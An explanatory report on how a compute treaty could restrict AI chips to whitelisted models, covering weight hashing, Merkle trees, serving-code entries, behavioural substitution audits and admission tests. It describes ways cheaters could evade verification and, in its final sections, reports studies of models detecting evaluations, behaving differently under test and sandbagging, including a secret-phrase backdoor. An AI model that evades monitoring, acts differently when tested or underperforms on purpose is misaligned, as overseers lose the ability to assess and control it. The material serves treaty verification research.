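# Model whitelists for AI hardware under a compute treaty

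## Why an AI agreement might list permitted models

Under an AI treaty, a model whitelist, sometimes called an "allowlist", would be an agreed list of the AI models that monitored chips may serve to users. It appears in proposals for an international agreement that would halt or slow the training of more capable AI while letting data centres keep running existing models. No treaty contains such a list, and the proposals differ in how explicitly they include one.

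### Basic terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does with any input. The biggest models have trillions of weights. Training sets these weights. A computer runs the model on an example, measures the error in its output, calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. "Serving" a model means doing inference for its users.

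Both kinds of work consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and AI chips are specialised for that. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, which treaty drafters use as a unit of computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision.

In cryptography, a hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the fingerprint. A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that ties someone to data without revealing it. If a company publishes the hash of its model's weights today and hands over a file next year, an inspector can check that it is the same file. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a secret key can produce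 and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It establishes who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since.

The prover owns the chips and must show that it is following the rules, and the verifier checks that it is. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country would be both a prover and a verifier.

### Stopping training without switching everything off

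Chips that run a chatbot can also be used to train a new model. A ban on large training runs therefore has to address every sizeable collection of AI chips, including those used only to serve customers. It can either require the chips to be shut off or require checks on what they are running.

Shutting down data centres is crude and expensive, but inspectors can check it, and it may be the only option available at short notice. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judged on 1 December that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, because the technical tools for checking workloads are not ready. He writes as an interested non-expert, but he seems right that these tools would let operators turn the data centres back on.

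A verifier could check what the chips run in more or less detail. The least detailed check is whether they are doing training or inference. Large-scale training normally needs chips to exchange huge updates to the weights, while a rack serving text only receives and sends text. A tight limit on the data passing between racks therefore hampers training and mostly spares inference, without anyone having to learn which model is running.

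A verifier would want to know which model is running as well as whether the chips are being used for training. Suppose a state trains a forbidden model on hidden chips, which can run relatively few copies of it. If the monitored data centres accept any weights, the state can run millions of copies there, and an inspector who checks only for training will find nothing wrong.

Reinforcement learning makes the trouble worse. In this kind of training the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and only then do the weights change. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. A cheat could run the attempts on monitored chips, compute the updates on a small hidden cluster, and send the new weights back for another round. Each visit to the monitored chips would look like ordinary serving. A list of fixed, permitted weights breaks that loop at the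 reloading step, because the updated weights are not on the list. (It has to be a list of permitted models rather than forbidden ones for much the same reason: nobody can forbid by name a model they have never heard of.)

Both arguments are based on how the technology works, not on trial results. However, a verifier needs closer access to confirm which model a rival's computers are running than to confirm that they are not training one, and the rival will worry about its secrets.

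### Three proposals, from implicit to explicit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest treaty text. It is a draft with commentary from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty aims to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its Executive Council and each hold a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the controls.

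Those controls begin with limits on the computation used in a training run. The draft prohibits any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Further training of a finished model, including one that predates the agreement, is capped at 10²³ FLOP. The main limit is deliberately set below the computation used for recent frontier models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025.

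A second set of rules covers the chips. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s running at 8-bit precision, which doubles their speed, and busy half the time, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. The threshold therefore fits the training limits, because a small unmonitored cluster can do the training that the draft leaves unrestricted but would take impractically long to do the training it bans.

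The draft requires continuous on-site verification of how declared facilities use their chips. Methods can include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power measurements, workload declarations and reruns of declared work. The technical body may also cap the chips' speed, their numerical precision or the bandwidth between them to tell permitted inference from prohibited training. If it still cannot get enough assurance, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors confirm that it stays off. Another version of the rules, *Article VII*, keeps the power-off requirement but gives these powers to an agency called the ISIA, which reruns declared workloads at its own facility.

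The "AI Technique Whitelist" in the MIRI draft is a list of approved training methods. It applies to training runs above 10²² FLOP and does not cover which models a data centre may serve. The commentary on serving refers to "old models" and to existing services such as current versions of ChatGPT, but the articles on training and chip use include no list that an inspector could use to tell an old model from a new one.

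Scher and colleagues would leave inference unrestricted because they want the halt to come before anyone has trained a dangerous system. In that case, they reason, existing models would be safe enough to run and the verifier would only need to watch for training. They write that controls on inference would require more invasive measures, and they regard it as infeasible to stop people using models whose weights are already public. But they accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe through inference, or could substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control inference as well as training. A whitelist is one form that control could take, so the later a halt comes, the more the MIRI draft would need something like one.

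Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they limit FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training. A whitelist, by contrast, applies to finished models, which testers can examine.

"AI 2040: Plan A" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) gives serving models a larger place. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 9 July 2026. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do, and the group stresses that it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

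Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, describes how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which each side may audit. The planners estimate that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage with them. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare. Meanwhile, companies keep training and selling AI inside the monitored sites, under a capability limit that both countries raise together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at roughly the level of the most gifted humans.

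A whitesite is an approved place, but its approval does not settle what may run there. The capability ceiling is closer to a whitelist, since someone has to decide which models fall under it. The checking scheme envisaged in the plan's separate enforcement supplement, the "Verification Plan", would include a list of approved serving programs and a list of approved weights. An inspector could rerun a sample of recorded work to check that the weights behind it were on the list. That list would have to grow every time the ceiling rose. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the set of permitted models would change slowly, with new ones coming only from small or specially authorised training runs.

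The plainest call for a whitelist is in a 2026 working paper from the same MIRI team. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, offers five example rules that rival governments might agree on, as a way of working out what a verification system would have to detect. Three of them bear directly on a list:

- Developers report their AI systems during and after training. A "system" here means the model together with its scaffold, the software that supplies it with prompts, tools and memory. They commit cryptographically to every saved version of the model, and to the scaffolds, without revealing them, and at least one independent body holds the commitments.
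- No system goes into use until it is on the whitelist, and this includes use inside the company that made it. One possible test for admission is a standard set of evaluations, which the parties could update.
- A blacklist forbids certain uses of any model, for example covert influence campaigns, fraud, or helping people who lack clearance with work related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

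The other two rules ask developers to keep models' written reasoning readable by human supervisors and governments to hold regular safety summits.

The clause on internal use closes a large gap. Without it, a company could use its strongest model to help develop the next one without ever "deploying" it in the ordinary sense of putting it on the market. The blacklist also introduces a second kind of permission, because a rule about people without clearance requires a list of people who have it.

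Cankaya argues that verifying rules like these requires far more evidence than verifying a ban on large training runs. Total training FLOP, or the share of chips doing inference, would reveal little about whether a given model was on the list. He wants records detailed enough to identify every pass of data through a model. Devices on the network cables would capture these records, and auditors would later check them by rerunning random samples. He also assumes a worst case in which the prover is a government colluding with all its companies to cheat, and the verifier is another such alliance trying to steal the prover's weights and code.

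He considers a whitelisted model secretly doing blacklisted work the hardest violation to catch. He reasons that a system that could detect this could also detect an unlisted model or a hidden training run, provided that its checks work by re-execution. Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a cheat who wants to stay hidden. It is enough that *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is what the cheat would lose if caught, and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

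Nobody has yet deployed the proposed system, and its whitelisting rule is two sentences long. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and published it to draw corrections. He hopes the equipment would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally under 1%, and take weeks or months to install, but these are requirements he has set, not results he has measured.

### Diplomacy in December 2026

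No treaty restricts which models AI chips may train or serve. In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, by the US Treasury Secretary's account, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made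 with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this understanding, and Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Also in November, his administration further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

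## How a list entry identifies a model

An inspector with a whitelist has to decide whether the parties approved what a chip is running. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that much of the work of checking compliance with AI rules is the same whatever the rules are. Someone has to identify which models, data and code a data centre used, while keeping them confidential, and can then run the agreed tests on them.

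### Why a product name is not enough

Developers can change the weights behind a name without changing the name. They can sell the same weights under several names, and one name can cover several models working together.

An American order of June 2026 identified models by name. On 9 June the developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was already supplying trusted organisations with Claude Mythos, a version of the model without the safeguards, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Three days later the White House barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. Names were enough because the government was dealing with one supplier that knew what both names referred to and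 obeyed, whereas an inspector in a rival's data centre can't count on either.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to what a treaty would need. Its documentation form has fields for a unique model name, the names of the public versions, and, where available, evidence of authenticity, such as a hash if the developer distributes files or a web address if it offers the model as a service. However, the weights behind a web address could change while the address stays the same, so a treaty would also need a hash for closed models.

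### From a file to a tree of hashes

The simplest entry is a hash of the whole weights file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes however large the file is. But an inspector must read the entire file for every check.

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, allows checks on parts of the file:

1. Cut the file into equal pieces and hash each one. These hashes are the "leaves".
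2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair, which leaves half as many hashes.
3. Repeat until one hash remains. This is the "root", and it goes on the whitelist.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights stored at one byte each, so its file is about 1 TB. Cutting the file into 1 GB pieces gives about 1,000 leaves. Padding brings them to 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so ten rounds of pairing produce the root. To prove that one piece belongs to the model, the prover supplies that piece and ten other hashes, one from each level. The inspector hashes the piece, joins the result to the first of the ten, hashes again, and continues up to the root. The ten hashes total 320 bytes. If the piece is wrong by even one bit, the final hash will not match the root on the list.

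At this piece size the tree saves little space, since a plain list of all the leaves would be only 32 kB. The tree becomes useful with smaller pieces. With 1 MB pieces there are a million leaves, but a proof still needs only twenty hashes, and the inspector's equipment handles a thousandth as much of the prover's secret data.

The number of pieces an inspector needs to check depends on how much of the model the cheater has changed. Loading a different model changes practically every piece, so one random check would probably expose the swap. If the cheater has edited only one piece in 1,000, checking ten at random will miss the edit 99% of the time. To rule out small edits, the inspector has to hash every piece. A processor that hashes 1 GB per second would take about 17 minutes to hash the whole terabyte, and 100 of them working in parallel would take ten seconds. A full check each time a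 rack loads a model therefore looks practical on paper.

Software companies already sign models in a similar way. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, published a standard format, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). The signing program hashes every file in a model's package, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model reads. It writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, which the developer signs. According to its documentation, the *model-signing 1.1.1* library verifies a download by checking the signature, recomputing the hashes and comparing them with the signed ones. HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, reports that Nvidia's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle site are adopting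 the format.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, requires developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others.

These standards protect a user from an outsider who has tampered with a model. Under a treaty, the suspect is the chip owner, who also controls the computer that would do the checking. A valid signature also establishes only who published a model, not whether anyone permits its use. A whitelist could use the manifest format and add the treaty body's signature to the developer's, but the verifier would need to trust the equipment that recomputes the hashes.

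### One model, many files

Any change to a model's bytes changes its hash. This helps detect small edits that strip out a model's safety training, but operators also make routine changes that alter the bytes and leave the behaviour almost the same.

The most important of these is lower precision. Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and serve it with 8 or 4, because smaller numbers take less memory and move faster. A trillion weights shrink from 2 TB to 1 TB or 0.5 TB, and the new file has a completely different hash. The effect on behaviour can be tiny. Cankaya cites a similar conversion, from floating-point arithmetic to whole numbers, which raised the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model from 6.520 to 6.528. Coarser rounding can do more damage to a model's performance.

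Operators also split models across chips, because a trillion weights do not fit on one, and the slices differ between a server with eight chips and a rack with 72. Serving programs use different file formats, and some need the tables of weights in another order or several tables merged into one. All these changes alter the hash of what is on any one chip, even though the numbers stay the same.

Recompiling the serving program for a new chip doesn't change the weights, but it can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order matters because computers round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds away each small number and gets 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. In a language model, a difference like this occasionally changes which word the model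 picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

One remedy is for the parties to register a single canonical file, with the weights at one precision and in one standard order. Splitting and reformatting then cause little trouble, because an inspector's software can put the slices back in order before hashing them. But rounding removes digits that nobody can recover, so operators would have to serve the model at the registered precision, even on chips that run faster at another.

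Another remedy is a list of approved conversions. The entry holds the root of the original file and names the programs that may transform it. An inspector picks a piece of the original, checks it against the root, runs the conversion and compares the output with what is on the chip. The conversion must give the same output every time, so if a rounding method uses sample text to choose its settings, the entry must specify that sample too.

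Accepting any rounded copy that is "close enough" to the original would be a mistake. An operator who may round each weight either up or down has a trillion free choices in a model with a trillion weights, equivalent to 125 GB of information. A cheat could use some of that freedom to change how the model behaves.

The parties could also give each variant its own entry, with its own hash and tests. This is the safest option for rounded copies, because a model might pass its tests at 16 bits and misbehave at 4, by accident or by design. But a model with three precisions, four chip layouts and five versions of serving software would need 60 entries.

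A mixture of these remedies seems best. A canonical order can deal with changes that software can exactly undo, while each precision gets its own tested entry. Cankaya's auditing scheme fits this arrangement, because auditors who rerun recorded work need the exact weights at the precision the chips used. The European Commission's form has a field for the models from which a developer derived a new one, and a whitelist could use something similar to link a rounded copy to its parent. (Fine-tuned copies are a harder case, because there the change in behaviour is the point.)

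Cankaya calls checking whether a system is on the list "an unambiguous and deterministic task", unlike deciding whether it belongs there. That is true once the parties have agreed which files count as the same model, but until then two honest inspectors could examine the same rack and disagree about whether the model on it is listed.

### Why the serving code belongs in the entry

Weights do nothing until a program loads them, multiplies them with the user's input and picks the next word. An operator who controls that program can evade a list of weights. The program could load a listed model, pass inspection, and then add a file of corrections that turns it into an unlisted one. It could also leave the listed weights in memory as a decoy while the chip runs something else, or train them further.

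Plan A's second list, of approved serving programs, would prevent these tricks. Whoever drafts the final rules would have to decide whether any approved program may run any approved weights. With 50 models and 20 programs, allowing every combination would mean 1,000 pairings, most of which nobody would have tested. A program that is harmless with one model might omit a filter that another model needs. Listing permitted pairs would prevent this but require more paperwork.

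The entry could be more or less detailed. For an exact rerun of a piece of work, Cankaya wants auditors to know five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the format the chips used;
- how the operator divided the work between chips;
- the versions of all the software, including custom kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip);
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chips processed together.

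Only the batch size changes during serving, so it belongs in a log. The weights, serving program, chip type and division of work could all go into the whitelist entry, but then every software update would require a new entry. A more practical entry might specify only the weights and the serving program and leave the rest to the operator's records. This would shorten the list, but auditors would depend more on operators keeping honest and complete records.

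### Products made of several models

A product that users experience as one model often contains several. A router, which is a small model or program, reads each request and sends it either to a model that uses less compute or to a stronger one. (Many large models also contain an internal router that chooses between groups of weights, but it is part of the weights file and needs no separate entry.) If the list includes only the stronger model, the other runs without permission. If it includes only the product name, the operator could add another model behind the router without changing the entry.

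A draft model is a small model that saves time by guessing the next few words for a large model. The large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which is quicker than writing the words one at a time. In the standard method, it accepts or rejects guesses by a rule that leaves the probability of each possible answer unchanged, so a tester can mostly ignore the draft model. Some operators loosen this rule for extra speed, and then the draft model does affect the answers. An inspector can't ignore the draft model in either case, because it is an extra set of weights on a monitored chip, and a helper that seems unimportant is a good place to hide something.

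The opposite worry with safety filters is that they will be removed. A filter is often a separate model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. If the list entry covers only the main model's weights, an operator can remove the filter and the hash will still match. Fable and Mythos illustrate the problem. If the safeguards are outside the weights, the hash of the weights is the same for the guarded and unguarded versions.

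An entry for such a product could list the root of each model, the hash of the program that connects them, and which parts must be present. A hash of the whole entry would then identify the product. Two products that share a filter could refer to the same root, so testers would not need to examine the filter twice. The entry could also include the prompts and tools around the models, although operators change those much more often.

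### Listing a model without revealing it

Developers can list a secret model by publishing only a commitment to it. Cankaya's reporting rule would extend such commitments to the training data used between saved versions.

For a completely new model, a plain hash hides the contents well, since nobody can guess a trillion numbers. A tree of hashes can leak a little, because each proof reveals some hashes of other parts of the file. If the secret model reuses unaltered parts of a public one, an inspector could recognise those parts by hashing the public file. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each piece before hashing it. The length of a proof also reveals the rough size of the model (ten levels mean between 513 and 1,024 pieces), unless the developer pads the tree.

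A commitment ties the developer to a file but does not prove that the file is safe, or even that it contains a working model. A dishonest developer could register a dangerous model and send the testers a harmless one. To prevent this, the computer that runs the tests has to load the weights, calculate the root itself, and release the test results together with that root. When a data centre later loads a model, equipment that the verifier trusts has to make the same calculation. Both machines handle the secret weights, so the developer needs assurance that only the root and the agreed results can leave them.

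Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for such machines. These cryptographic methods let a prover show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A developer could prove that a particular answer came from the committed weights while keeping the weights secret. But the proofs take a long time to produce. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) by a 13-billion-weight model. The pass itself takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, which that chip can do in well under a second, so the proof takes thousands of times longer. He thinks this may be acceptable if auditors demand proofs only for a small random sample.

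The usual systems hide the weights but reveal the architecture, such as the number of layers, which developers may regard as a trade secret. Cankaya points to newer work that hides the architecture too and reveals only the model's approximate scale. So far, this work applies to convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images.

### Recognising a model by its behaviour

A verifier could also try to identify a model from its answers, without access to the weights file or the chip. Rounding the weights or reformatting the file would then interfere less with identification, since the altered copy behaves much like the original.

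Research on this has a commercial motive. A company that sells access to a well-known model can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for such substitution using only the text that customers receive. The auditor needs a copy of the genuine model, and proceeds as follows:

1. Send the service a set of prompts, and run each answer through the genuine model to see how probable it finds every token. The less probable the token, the greater its "surprisal" *s* (minus the logarithm of the probability).
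2. Give each answer a score, *z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*², where *H* is the surprisal the model would expect at that point if it were writing the text itself, and *σ*² is the variance. Text that the genuine model wrote should score near zero.
3. Adjust for the service's settings. Honest companies run the same model with different degrees of randomness, called the temperature, and with other settings that shift all the scores together. The auditor finds the one temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero.
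4. Count the answers that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are too many. The auditor sets the threshold by running the genuine model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, so that none of them causes a false alarm more than 5% of the time.

If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, only about one honest answer in 740 would exceed 3, so a batch of 200 would usually contain none.

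The TokenRhythm team tried the test on 26 apparently honest services offering two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. The team then mixed answers from other models into batches of 200. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, and the median was 99%. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one chip. The team's own adaptations of two older methods, calibrated to tolerate the same range of honest settings, never detected substitution when a tenth of the answers were substituted.

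The poor results came when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, which is the same size as the genuine model and one release older. On short answers with fixed settings, the test detected it 33% or 42% of the time, depending on which supplier provided its answers. On longer answers with ordinary settings, the test detected one supplier's copy 69% of the time and the copy on the developer's own platform 0% of the time. Even when the copy on the developer's platform produced a quarter of the answers, the detection rate was 7%. Both suppliers were nominally running the same model, so the gap presumably comes from differences in how they served it.

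This is a serious weakness for a treaty, because a cheat would have good reason to serve a listed model's unlisted successor, which is a close relative. A cheat could also replace the listed model completely, whereas the experiments tested replacement only up to 25%. An auditor would then have more suspicious text to examine, but the whole batch would shift at once, and the temperature adjustment is designed to cancel such shifts.

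Testing behaviour does not avoid the argument about variants either. The team treated services using 16-bit or 8-bit weights as honest and analysed those using 4-bit weights separately. It also had to accept configurations with "presence penalties", settings that make a model less likely to repeat itself, because the developer's own service would otherwise have failed the test.

Besides picking a similar model, a determined opponent can recognise test questions and answer those with the genuine model, or mix real and substitute answers at random. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes both methods and suggests trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that produce evidence of which program they are running, but providers would have to adopt them. Behavioural tests also need a service that the auditor can query, and a state running an unlisted model for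 its own researchers would not offer one. *API-TAIL* requires the genuine weights as well, so it cannot be used for a model listed only as a commitment unless the developer runs the test inside a secure facility.

Behavioural tests are therefore too weak to define a list entry, but they could be an easy way to decide where inspectors should look. If 1,000 honest services all had the highest false-alarm rate in the study, one round of tests would wrongly flag about 69 of them. Inspectors could clear each one by checking the hashes of its weights and serving code.

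## How models would be chosen for the list

An inspector can use hashes to check whether a model is on the list, but someone first has to decide which models belong there. This question comes up in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing the AI research that the MIRI draft treaty would ban. Scher co-wrote the draft, which would also ban large training runs. AI models can increasingly do research themselves, so one of the 28 ways is to stop monitored chips from running any model that could do it.

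### Permitted names, forbidden names or a size limit

Scher mentions two alternatives to a whitelist. A blocklist permits every model except those it names, and a rule based on a property, such as size, permits any model below a certain limit.

He leans towards a whitelist because AI capabilities are difficult to verify, which makes it hard to rule out that a given model could do banned research. If the chips must not run such models, they should run only models that have been cleared.

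A blocklist misses unknown models, and it is very easy to evade if its entries are hashes, because changing a single weight in a forbidden model produces a file whose hash is not on the list. The same change doesn't get a forbidden model past a whitelist, which allows only listed files.

A size limit is the easiest rule to check, but size is a poor guide to ability. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 10 billion weights therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP on a trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 20 trillion. The longer run would exceed the MIRI draft's main limit and should produce a much more capable model, although both model files would be the same size.

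Scher's argument has a gap, though. If nobody can verify what a model is unable to do, nobody can verify it for whitelisted models either. A whitelist only limits how many models the parties can be wrong about. Suppose each admission has a 1% chance of being a dangerous mistake, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is then about 10% for a list of ten models and 39% for a list of 50, and a list of 500 is almost certain to contain one. So the argument supports a short whitelist, which would be more restrictive.

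The drawback of a whitelist is that the parties may leave off harmless models. Let *q* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* the harm a dangerous model would do, and *B* the benefit that users lose if the parties refuse a harmless one. Refusing a model makes sense when *q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *B*. If *H* is a thousand times *B*, the parties should refuse any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous.

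For general-purpose chatbots, this favours Scher. The risk is not negligible, and *B* is small because someone who can't use an unlisted chatbot can use a listed one. Scher's approach looks much worse for a program that transcribes a rare language or reads X-rays, which is very unlikely to be dangerous and may have no substitute. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty's definition of AI may be too broad, and that it should not cover obviously safe systems such as spellcheckers and image recognition. A whitelist based on that definition would need an entry for each of these systems.

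A sensible compromise would be to exempt small models and whitelist the rest. Many narrow tools wouldn't need to be listed anyway, because they can run on the clusters of up to 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. The parties would have to set the exemption well below the size of any model that worries them, since small models keep getting better.

### Models that already exist

The simplest admission test is age. The parties could pick a date and admit every model that existed by then. The MIRI draft does roughly this by letting companies keep serving old models. A developer could prove a model's age by publishing its hash before the date. People have already used these models, often for months or years, so their more obvious dangers have had time to appear.

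But a hash only proves that a file existed. A company that expected the treaty could register hundreds of unreleased models the night before the cutoff date, and nobody would have any experience with them. The parties could prevent this by admitting only models that were on public sale by that date. They could also choose a date before the negotiations began, although developers who had published no hash by then would need some other proof of what they were serving.

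A bigger problem is that a model's age is a poor guide to its danger when the newest "old" models are very capable. Scher and colleagues judged in their draft that the models existing as of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much by inference alone. That judgement is now out of date. The heads of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, wrote to the prime minister on 30 November about the automation of AI research. According to Inc. Russia (2026), they wrote that in August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from below 1% in February. A cut-off date at the end of 2026 would therefore admit models that already do the sort of work Scher and colleagues want to keep off the chips.

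### Models trained with little computation

A compute threshold, which limits the computation used to train a model, can admit new models as well as old ones. Inspectors who watch a training run can check how much it uses fairly well. They can't determine this from the finished weights, however, so for a model that predates the treaty they would depend on the developer's records. Most of today's popular chatbots would exceed the threshold if the parties used the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

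The threshold also becomes less protective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²⁴ FLOP, right at the limit, after one year and with about 3 × 10²³ after two. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

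The MIRI draft restricts research partly to stop this erosion. But Scher reports that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount of hardware he considers practically undetectable.

A developer can also get around the threshold without new research by training a small model on the answers of a much stronger one, because the computation counted for the small model's training run does not include the computation used to train the stronger one. The parties would have to ask where the training data came from as well as how much computation the developer used.

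### Models that pass an agreed set of evaluations

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. They address the danger more directly than age or FLOP, and Cankaya suggests using a standard set of them to decide which models to admit to his whitelist.

An evaluation can prove that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, if the model succeeds during the test. Failure is much harder to interpret. If a model fails the same kind of task 300 times out of 300, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/300, or 1%. But a data centre could make a million attempts, and a 1% success rate would then mean 10,000 successes. The calculation also covers only the prompts, tools and working time that the testers used. A more skilled user might get much better performance from the same weights.

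Testers can try to match that cleverer user by fine-tuning the model on the task and giving it better tools. Scher expects serious evaluations to include this, but he writes that "upper bounding an AI's capabilities is not currently feasible", citing earlier work by his MIRI colleagues. This is the central difficulty for a whitelist, because the parties want an upper bound.

Models also increasingly recognise tests. Drawing on AISI's testing of frontier models before release, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026) that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of episodes in one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

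A model can notice a test and still behave normally, so evaluators need to know whether noticing changes its behavior. Anthropic has tried to measure this using tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. He reasonably objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the awareness affected those choices, in either direction or size.

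Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, published by OpenAI, in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. The test measured whether a model respects warnings. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real ones. Contrary to what most people would guess, they behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

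This seems to be because the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. When models correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, they did so 61% of the time, compared with only 23% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Still, if a score depends on what the model thinks the examiner wants, it could be too high or too low, and the parties can't fix that by adding a safety margin in one direction.

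A model may deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of an AISI report, says that models can sometimes do this when prompted to. As of January, there was no evidence that they do it spontaneously. Prompted sandbagging alone would be a problem under a treaty, because a state that wants its model on the list could train it to fail dangerous tasks unless a secret phrase appears in the request. Testers with access to the weights might train this behaviour away, but they couldn't be sure they had succeeded.

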